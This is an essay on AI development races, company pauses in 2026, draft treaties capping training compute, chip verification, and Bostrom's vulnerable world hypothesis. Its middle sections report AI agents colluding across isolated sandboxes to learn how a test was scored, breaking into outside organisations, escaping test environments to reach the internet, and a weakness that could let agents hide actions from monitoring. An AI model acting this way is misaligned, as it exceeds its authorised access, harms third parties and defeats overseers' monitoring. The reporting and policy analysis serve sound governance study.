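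Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that coordination is as hard as people assume. She notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all say that AI poses a huge risk. They are rich, powerful and clever, and she doubts that, if they decided together to pause, they would fail to persuade the others they needed or to work out how to check and police the agreement. They would also need China's leader, but she sees no obvious reason why he would refuse to talk or ignore a danger to his own country. She suspects that the four are not trying very hard.

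Grace's argument fits Olson's exception for small groups. It is also strong if the companies are in a stag hunt, where promises may be enough to secure cooperation.

The best reply is that the four men may disagree about how large the risk is. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and someone who puts it at 50% can both sincerely call the risk huge. As in the two-developer game, the first may race even though the second would hold back if he trusted the others. The most optimistic developer may then decide for everyone, as with the unilateralist's curse.

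Even people who agree on the total danger of a race may overlook the part of it that the next step adds. If each new model brings a 2% risk of catastrophe, twenty models together bring a risk of 33%, but a company deciding whether to build one of them sees a probable success and a product that customers want. The company also has a 74% chance of releasing 15 such models without a catastrophe, and it may then treat its record as proof that its methods are safe. Each step brings only part of the prize, so dividing a race into steps does not in itself make racing more worthwhile. But a company can measure the extra revenue from a new model much more easily than the extra danger.

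Negotiations among the four might fail for this reason, but that is a poor excuse for not trying. The four could agree in advance on what evidence would make them all stop, even if they disagree about how likely they are to find it.

### What AI companies did in 2026

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, December 2025) argued that AI developers are in a severe form of the prisoner's dilemma and that voluntary pauses "fail to materialize". Within a year, two leading companies had paused some of their work.

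In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to how the leading team behaves in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a developer can be only as careful as its lead allows.

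In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the letter urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow frontier AI. The signatories did not promise to stop work themselves.

The same month, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them on hacking. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

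Anthropic also disclosed in July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency. In an Indian Express column, *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, the policy researcher Bharath Reddy writes that agents from Google DeepMind and Meta also escaped their test environments and reached outside systems. He blames the poor design of those environments. These failures look like the neglect of safety that race models predict, but companies without rivals also make careless mistakes.

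OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on models that OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was moving resources to safety as well. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had stopped cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

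On 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one measure it could take alone. Altman, Hassabis and Musk expressed support, and Altman promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Other critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of the largest companies.

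OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time it stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

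### Restraint or repair?

The pauses count against the strictest version of the race theory, in which no company ever stops while its rivals continue. But they are weak evidence that any company gave up something useful for the sake of others. OpenAI could not reliably keep its agents inside its own test environments, and they were breaking into other people's systems. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It had good reasons to fix these problems whatever its rivals did, and a company in that position could gain by pausing for repairs even if it cared nothing about the risk to humanity.

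Both of OpenAI's pauses ended after it had strengthened its security. Neither was meant to last until safety research caught up with its models' capabilities, which is what Amodei's essay called for. A better possible example of restraint is OpenAI's decision in September, reported by Reuters, to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI may simply have been withholding a faulty product, because in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

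It is hard to tell whether rivals used the pauses to gain ground. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's second pause began, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before that pause ended. Companies prepare such launches over months, so the timing does not show that either company sped up to take advantage. Neither company postponed its launch in response to the pause.

OpenAI probably lost little by pausing for 11 days. In Gan's model, a month's head start improves a company's odds against a rival by about 8%, so an 11-day lead would improve them by less than 3%. The common rule in the same model would lengthen the race by 51 months. An 11-day pause is too short to show whether a company would make a large sacrifice, or whether its rivals would follow.

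The leaders' statements in September are also hard to interpret. If the race is a stag hunt, a call for a general slowdown may persuade others to slow down too, but if it is a prisoner's dilemma, an executive can make the same call and keep racing without giving anything up. Altman's and Musk's support for Amodei fits either case. The companies' clearest joint commitment, the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, sets no limit on the speed of development, as Gan notes.

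A promise to accept independent evaluators is more useful, because it would let rivals check whether a company is holding back. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, a competitor that relied on OpenAI's public statements could have believed the pause was still in force. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published a review they had carried out at OpenAI earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting safeguards in live use, but they had not verified the repairs.

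## What would a limit on AI that states could enforce require?

A company can pause its own work for a few weeks, but it can start again whenever it likes and can't hold back its rivals. For a binding limit, governments would have to agree on what to count, how to check it and what to do about anyone who exceeded the limit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) answer these questions in unusual detail. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks AI companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe. Their draft treaty would stop the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades, but people could keep using existing systems.

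### A ceiling on training

The draft limits the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, while inspectors can measure computing power.

| Size of training run | Rule |
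|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, approved methods only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

Developers could also not add more than 10^23 FLOP of training to a model that existed before the treaty.

The draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the ceiling. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, players who didn't know where the danger began broke their pledges. The draft deals with this problem by attaching penalties to a known limit, whether or not the danger begins there.

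For a training run between the two limits, the developer would show inspectors its code and training data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would have to approve the run in writing.

The United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council that governs the treaty, and the council could act only when both agreed. A technical body would do the daily work. Its director could change the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

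Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years, so other countries would have to join too. Members could buy and run AI chips under supervision, while outsiders normally could not get them, so the treaty would reward membership much as the Montreal Protocol's trade rules did. Taiwan makes most AI chips, but China disputes its status, so it could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

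### Finding and counting the chips

Each country would have 120 days to find every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used to train AI. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Large data centres could stay where they were if inspectors could monitor them, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a declared site and use them remotely. Each government would submit a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers, update it every 90 days and announce any transfer two weeks ahead. A broken chip would still count until inspectors had certified that it had been destroyed.

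Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because few companies make the most advanced ones. High-bandwidth memory, another part that AI chips need, also comes mainly from two or three companies. But China is building its own supply chain, and inspectors would need access to that too.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Governments could use sales records, electricity consumption, satellite images and informants, to whom members would offer asylum, to find them. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP of training in about a week and 10^24 in two years. The table extends this calculation to larger clusters, assuming the chips work together without loss of efficiency, and adds their view of how easily governments could find each cluster.

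| H100s | Cost of chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Could governments find them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3 million | 4 months | 32 years | With difficulty |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 3 hours | 12 days | Yes |

Someone with 1,000 hidden chips could exceed the ceiling in 12 days, long before the next register update, and might never be caught. But a model slightly above the ceiling would probably not be dangerous. Training one with 10^26 FLOP, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report, would require hiding those 1,000 chips for three years or using a site too large to hide. The low ceiling therefore leaves room for inspectors to miss small violations.

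Inspectors would also have to know what the declared chips were doing. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one, so slow cables between them could prevent training while leaving existing services available. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. If they still couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Chips with built-in monitoring would make inspections less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop versions that a government could not secretly defeat.

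### Better methods weaken the ceiling

Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance falls by a factor of three a year, based on *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024). That estimate is uncertain and covers models only up to 2023. Ho and colleagues found that the computing power needed halves every 5 to 14 months, which means it falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year.

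If the annual factor is *r*, a model that now takes *C* FLOP to train will fit under a ceiling of *L* after

log(*C*/*L*) / log(*r*) years.

The first row of the table supposes that a ban on research slows the improvement to a factor of 1.3.

| Annual improvement | Years until a model 10 times over the ceiling fits under it | Years until a model 100 times over fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 8.8 | 17.6 |
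| 1.8 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5.3 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Scher and colleagues based their ceiling on the training methods of August 2025. If methods have become three times as efficient each year since then, a training run at the ceiling in December 2026 would achieve about as much as a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP did in August 2025, which is roughly the scale of DeepSeek-R1.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes an international agency that could lower the limit as algorithms improve. But if algorithms improved threefold each year, the agency would have to lower a limit of 10^24 FLOP to about 4 × 10^21 after five years to keep capabilities where they were. Sixteen H100s, which the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, could do that much computation in three days.

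Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that makes general AI cheaper to train or AI chips more efficient, and research on training a model across many scattered sites. If 60 groups of 16 chips could work together over the internet without losing efficiency, they could finish in 12 days a training run that would take one group two years. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which Scher also worked on, likewise argues that controlling computing power alone would let progress continue through better data and algorithms.

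A ban on research would be much harder to verify than a ceiling on training. Large chip clusters are easier to detect because they use a lot of electricity, but a few people with ordinary computers may be able to develop a new algorithm. Scher and colleagues hope that inspectors could interview the small number of experts, perhaps 5,000 at the leading companies. Inspectors could also check the code of approved training runs for unfamiliar methods. They might still miss a breakthrough until it was too late. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to two years of ordinary progress.

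The draft also assumes that existing AI systems can't do much to improve AI. That was more plausible in 2025 than it is now, because companies have since then handed much more of their research over to AI. If trained models can discover better algorithms, inspectors would have to check how people use models as well as which models they train, which would be far more intrusive.

### What would follow a breach?

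A country that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. The Executive Council could then order an inspection, and the country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could impose extra monitoring, require the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions.

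This procedure could work against most countries, but not against the United States or China. Because the council acts only by consensus, either country could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had cheated. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by having both countries gather their own intelligence and receive everything the technical body learns. In practice, each would have to rely on its own spies to catch the other and on its own power to respond.

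As a last resort, the draft allows "protective actions". A member with credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment. Other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. Neither China nor the United States seems likely to keep this promise after an attack on its own data centres. It is also unclear whether either would risk a nuclear war to stop a training run whose danger was uncertain. The threat is more believable against a weaker country, as the bombing of Iran's enrichment plants shows, but it would also give that country a reason to hide its chips.

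### Permission instead of prohibition

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a treaty that would let frontier development continue under conditions. A developer that crossed a computing threshold would have to undergo audits. Public AI safety institutes would test the developer's model during development, with access to its inner workings, while accredited private firms could check the company's security and safety procedures. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the government would have to make the developer pause. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power they used.

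Scholefield and colleagues leave the threshold for the institutes to set. The treaty proposals they review put it anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a 10,000-fold difference. They also find that suggestions for how often to revise it range from every couple of months to once a year.

A conditional treaty would sacrifice much less than a general halt if the models turned out to be safe. But it depends on tests that cannot yet establish safety. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, also points out that although a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. It may answer questions about biology correctly and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. An institute could therefore struggle to justify a pause.

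Other researchers would require developers to prove that their systems are safe, but they admit that nobody can yet do this fully. If institutes insisted on proof, the conditional treaty would become a ban in practice, but it would restrain developers very little if weak evidence were enough.

Because of secrecy, each institute might be able to run the most revealing tests only on models from its own country. China would then have to trust an American institute to stop an American company, whereas the stricter draft would put Chinese inspectors on the site.

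### How should a limit end?

Companies and governments will care about when they can resume development, but this question has received little attention in proposals for limiting AI. Finke looked for guidance in the treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, but none of those he surveyed has criteria for ending the treaty altogether. They mostly set out how a single country may leave. Several arms treaties let a member withdraw if it judges that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

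AI differs from most of these cases because a limit might become unnecessary. Nobody expects nuclear weapons to become harmless, but researchers may learn to build advanced AI safely. Scher and colleagues would keep the limit until safety research has years of proven success, experts agree that the methods work, and there are strong controls on misuse. Finke thinks the conditions for lifting it should match the real danger as closely as possible, but also leave states enough independence that they will sign and not cheat. Ideally, everyone could also tell when the conditions had been met.

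These aims conflict. A fixed date for ending the limit is easy to verify but does not depend on the danger, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. A period without accidents might only show that the permitted systems were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose. Tests of safety measures measure the danger more directly but can mislead. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

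Finke therefore recommends a limit that lasts five years, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. He takes the idea from the Vienna Convention of 1985, under which governments studied the ozone problem before committing to cuts. Because AI develops so much faster, he would impose the restrictions first and settle the conditions for lifting them later.

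If extending the limit requires every member's consent, a government that wants to resume development can reject every proposal and wait for the limit to expire. Finke suggests that the treaty could instead require the consent of only some members, though the largest powers would probably insist on being among them.

Finke would also let a country leave the treaty after four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the treaty obtaining enough chips to match its leading members and starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when the work began could be free to respond by the time it finished. With a much longer notice period, the treaty would hold back its members while an outsider overtook them. If no outsider could do this, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

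Scher and colleagues would require a year's notice before a member withdraws because they worry more about a member leaving to race. During that year, the country would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making AI chips. A government determined to race would have little reason to comply, so the rule depends on the other members' readiness to use force.

Finke's four-month notice period also makes less sense if the ceiling is as low as 10^24 FLOP. He assumes a limit at about the scale of a large modern data centre, but 100 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in four months without any new construction. The right notice period therefore depends on the ceiling and on how well members can track chips outside the treaty.

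### What governments have agreed

Governments have signed nothing close to either proposal. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose also includes an outside auditor, but the auditor's findings could lead a government to stop a training run.

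Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government had announced that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called it simply an AI dialogue. The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but neither government would learn from it how large a model the other was training.

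The November meetings included a statement in Shenzhen on human control of military AI. Such a commitment concerns who makes decisions when armies use AI, so a country could keep it and still train systems as powerful as it liked. Both governments have also said they will not slow development. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

### Why the two powers might refuse

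The United States and China might not want even a well-designed treaty. Finke estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up that lead. A president who expects AI to decide future wars would be reluctant to trade it for inspections. China might have the opposite objection, that the American advantage could persist while the freeze lasted because everyone could keep using existing models.

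Inspections would also expose military secrets. The draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, and defence ministries would probably insist on them. But rivals would suspect cheating at military data centres in particular.

The history of nuclear weapons gives sceptics some support. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under international control. In one of the works reviewed, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. They expect no comparable agreement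 on AI until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance would look like.

Hatz notes that AI may be even harder to control than nuclear technology, partly because it has so many civilian uses. She still finds the comparison useful, partly because it shows which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

The sceptics are persuasive about what the two governments want today, but less so in claiming that no agreement could ever serve both. Like the two developers in the earlier example, a government that came to fear losing control of its own systems would have more reason to accept a mutual halt. It would still need evidence that the other side had stopped, which better verification could provide.

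### Could a narrow agreement grow?

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept their full treaty at once. They describe a possible path that begins with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential services. The two governments would then set up secure communication lines, exchange confidential information about their data centres once a year and warn each other before large training runs. They would test inspection methods before committing to a ceiling. The incident channel could be an early step on this path, though neither government has presented it as one.

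Nuclear test bans grew in a similar way. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because countries couldn't detect them reliably. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but they did not ratify the agreement until 1990, after settling on better ways to measure them. Governments can therefore start with what they can check and extend an agreement as their methods improve. But this process took 27 years, and a ceiling on AI training could become mostly ineffective in less than five.

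An agreement can also grow without gaining much force, as the Paris Agreement did. Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties have worked best when they concern trade or finance and include means of enforcement. Members of an AI agreement could sell advanced chips only to countries that report their large training runs. This would give other countries a reason to join without requiring anyone to stop development, and would create the records needed for a later ceiling.

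Such an agreement would work only if the main chip-making countries applied the rule to themselves. Otherwise, other countries would see it as another Baruch Plan. A government can start tracking chip sales and funding research into tamper-resistant monitoring without a treaty, and it has good reason to begin early. If two governments decided to stop after a serious accident, they could agree on a ceiling within days, but unless their chips could already be monitored remotely, they would have to send inspectors to every large data centre or switch the machines off.

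## How much freedom would preventing catastrophe cost?

A limit on AI training would leave most people alone, since few own half a million dollars' worth of chips. A ban on AI research would intrude further, because inspectors would have to question thousands of scientists about their ideas. If anyone could build a catastrophic technology at home, governments might be able to prevent this only by watching everyone.

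In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck rather than care. Nuclear weapons, for example, happened to require rare materials. If glass, metal and a battery had been enough to make one, he expects people would have destroyed many cities.

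Nick Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. States also have no reliable way to solve coordination problems among themselves, especially when national security is at stake. People's motives vary widely. Many people act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

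| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Mass destruction becomes easy enough for a few malicious people | Home-made nuclear bombs |
| **2a** | Powerful actors have an incentive to use a devastating technology | A nuclear arms race in which striking first is safe |
| **2b** | Many people each gain by doing slight damage, which adds up | A worse form of global warming |
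| **0** | People use a technology in good faith, unaware of a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Type 2b includes only a hypothetical form of global warming, in which temperatures rise by 15°C or 20°C instead of about 3°C. Bostrom places arms races in type 2a. During the Cold War, each superpower had submarines that could retaliate after a nuclear attack. If submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had reason to strike first. A race to superintelligence could also belong to type 2a, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to a more reckless rival.

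### Why would governments have to watch everyone?

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He thinks stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe. He thinks slowing the most dangerous research makes sense, but would mostly delay the danger.

Changing people's motives also achieves little if a handful of malicious people is enough to cause devastation. Suppose a new weapon would let one person kill between a million and ten billion people, with each power of ten equally likely. Halving the number of malicious people helps only if the weapon's power is within a factor of two of the threshold for devastation. The range spans four powers of ten, and a factor of two is about 0.3 of one, so the risk falls by only 7% or 8%. Bostrom's own rough estimate is 5% or 10%.

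The remaining options are policing and global governance. Domestic surveillance does little to prevent an arms race, since a state that controls its citizens perfectly can still start a war. A global authority could forbid every state from using the weapon. To stop home-made bombs, each state would have to police its own people, and a global authority would have to compel any state that refused. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it refused in order to protect its citizens' constitutional right to privacy.

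Preventing global warming requires much less surveillance, even in his worse version. Emissions take time to build up, so governments can penalise polluters afterwards, and it does not matter if a few escape punishment.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very effective policing might involve. Everyone wears a device around the neck, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to a central system. AI software looks for suspicious activity and alerts a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. Savings on ordinary crime might more than pay for it.

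False alarms could be a bigger problem than the price. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they could, whatever the punishment. One in a million of the world's 8 billion people is 8,000. If the software flagged 99% of them and one in a thousand of everyone else, it would miss 80 plotters, and officers would have to pick out the other 7,920 from among about 8 million innocent people. Bostrom thinks that after losing a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

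He also argues that governments may have to prepare before the danger appears, because a surveillance system takes years to build, while a dangerous discovery can spread online within hours. They could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admits that such "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it.

Bostrom presents all of this as conditional. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false, and he does not judge whether surveillance and global governance would be desirable overall. His critics sometimes miss this, and one reader of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complains in a comment that the essay criticises Bostrom for positions he only analyses.

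Much of his conclusion follows from his definition of a vulnerable world as one that faces devastation unless it leaves the semi-anarchic condition. People can accept the reasoning and still disagree about how likely such a world is, whether narrower measures would be enough, and whether the new powers would be more dangerous than the technology.

### Coercion by agreement

Earlier dangers led people to similar conclusions. According to the online entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell told the House of Lords in 1945 that he could picture London's monuments in ruins, and that the world had to abolish war, not just make it rare. Over the next few years, Russell argued that Western countries should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy.

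In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) recommended only "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by most of the people affected. He wrote that a bank robber acts as if the bank were a commons, and that society does not rely on appeals to his conscience. The coercion could be mild, such as making long parking stays expensive instead of forbidding drivers to park all day.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, both countries would vote to fine whichever of them failed to show restraint, because each would then get 1 instead of 0. Each would give up an option and gain an outcome it could not reach alone. Similarly, Hardin held that people became freer when they agreed to outlaw robbery.

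But Hardin required only a majority to agree. People who think the danger is imaginary, or who would lose their livelihood, may never consent. His main concern was population growth, so his argument would let a majority limit how many children everyone else could have. He recognised that officials might abuse such powers and called for ways to keep them honest, but he left others to invent these.

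### Do autocracies cut emissions faster?

In the 1970s, some writers doubted that democracies could act in time. The economist Robert Heilbroner thought people were too selfish and short-sighted to avoid environmental catastrophe. In *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), he predicted wars, famines and greater authoritarianism, according to EBSCO's *Heilbroner Predicts Growth Limits*. In a hostile review, *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect*, Kirkus Reviews took the book's main message to be a call for a static society based on tradition.

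The political scientist William Ophuls, who published *Ecology and the Politics of Scarcity* in 1977, argued that environmental problems could not be solved through cooperation because of the tragedy of the commons. He found the case for a government with major coercive powers "overwhelming". He later emphasized self-restraint more, though he still thought governments would have to use coercion if it failed.

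The case for a strong government has some merit. Voters pay for climate policy now, while most of the benefits arrive many elections later. Before then, opponents can win power and repeal the policy, as they did in Australia. A ruler who faces no elections could keep it in place even if voters objected.

Yet autocracies have not done clearly better. Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer's *National Institutions and Global Public Goods* (2009) compared 185 countries between 1990 and 2004 and found that democracies made stronger commitments on climate change, but that the effect of democracy on emissions was ambiguous. Marina Povitkina's *The Limits of Democracy in Tackling Climate Change* (2018) covered 144 countries from 1970 to 2011 and found that more democratic countries had lower emissions only where corruption was low. Such comparisons cannot fully separate the effects of democracy from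 those of wealth and industry, but they give little support to the idea that autocracy is the remedy.

China's autocratic government has built clean energy on an enormous scale, but it has struggled to control local officials. In 2010, some of them cut off electricity to homes and factories to meet energy-saving targets. In 2015, revised statistics showed that China had been burning up to 17% more coal a year than the government had disclosed. Officials who fear punishment for missing a target have a reason to report that they met it, and citizens of an autocracy have few ways to expose them.

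A dictator also faces the same international incentives as a president. In Nordhaus's example, a country that cuts emissions alone loses money, whoever governs it. Autocracy may help a ruler overcome opponents at home, if the ruler doesn't depend on oil revenue, but it doesn't stop free-riding between countries. Heilbroner's and Ophuls's pessimism about cooperation therefore supports a world government, if it supports any form of government.

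### A democratic federation by 2150

Bess wants a global government that isn't a dictatorship. He proposes to build it in small steps, perhaps by 2150, as a democratic federation based on a reformed United Nations. National governments would still do most of the governing, and the UN would coordinate only global matters such as military security, climate change and dangerous technologies.

Voting power in UN institutions would be weighted, and the Security Council would better reflect economic and military strength. The federation could use sanctions and collective military force against countries that cheated. Bess knows that many people imagine a world government as either tyrannical or powerless. He answers that each step would bring its own benefits, and that institutions once dismissed as utopian have become ordinary. In 1950, Western European countries were recovering from a devastating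 war, and four decades later they signed the Maastricht Treaty, which bound them in a partial union.

The European Union is an encouraging precedent, but its members were democracies that joined voluntarily and were free to leave, as Britain did in 2020. Bess's federation would have to include dictatorships, and it could hardly let a country leave to build a forbidden weapon. The federation would need enough force to restrain a great power, so its members' freedom would depend on who controlled that force.

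The timetable is also far too slow for AI if dangerous systems arrive within years. Bess therefore proposes interim measures, such as treaties on destabilising weapons and research on AI safety, and says these would be worthwhile even if the federation never formed.

### When the protector is the catastrophe

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a world government could itself be a catastrophe. He wrote a chapter on totalitarianism for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In an excerpt on Econlib (2005), he observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after 12 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to relax after Mao died.

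Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived. He thinks their weak point was succession, because a new leader might not share the old one's commitment. Rival countries made such a change more likely. A totalitarian state that isolated its future leaders from foreign influence would fall behind its rivals, but without that isolation the leaders might lose faith in the system. A world government could isolate everyone because it would have no rivals to fall behind. Caplan also worries about any technology that helps a regime solve the succession problem.

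Such a regime might never end. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who classes a permanent dystopia with extinction as an existential catastrophe because either would destroy humanity's long-term prospects. People also could not flee, or "vote with their feet", as the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* puts it.

Caplan recalls on Econlib (2008) that he estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. In the chapter, he lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25% if only one remains. He admits that these figures involve guesswork, but a supporter of world government would have to reject them or believe that its benefits justify the higher risk.

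By Caplan's estimates, moving from many countries to a single world government raises the probability of lasting totalitarianism by 24.9 percentage points. If lasting totalitarianism is half as bad as extinction, a world government would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than about 12.5 points to be worth that risk. Someone who puts the total chance of extinction at 5% should therefore reject world government, while someone who puts it at 50% and thinks a world government would remove most of it should accept.

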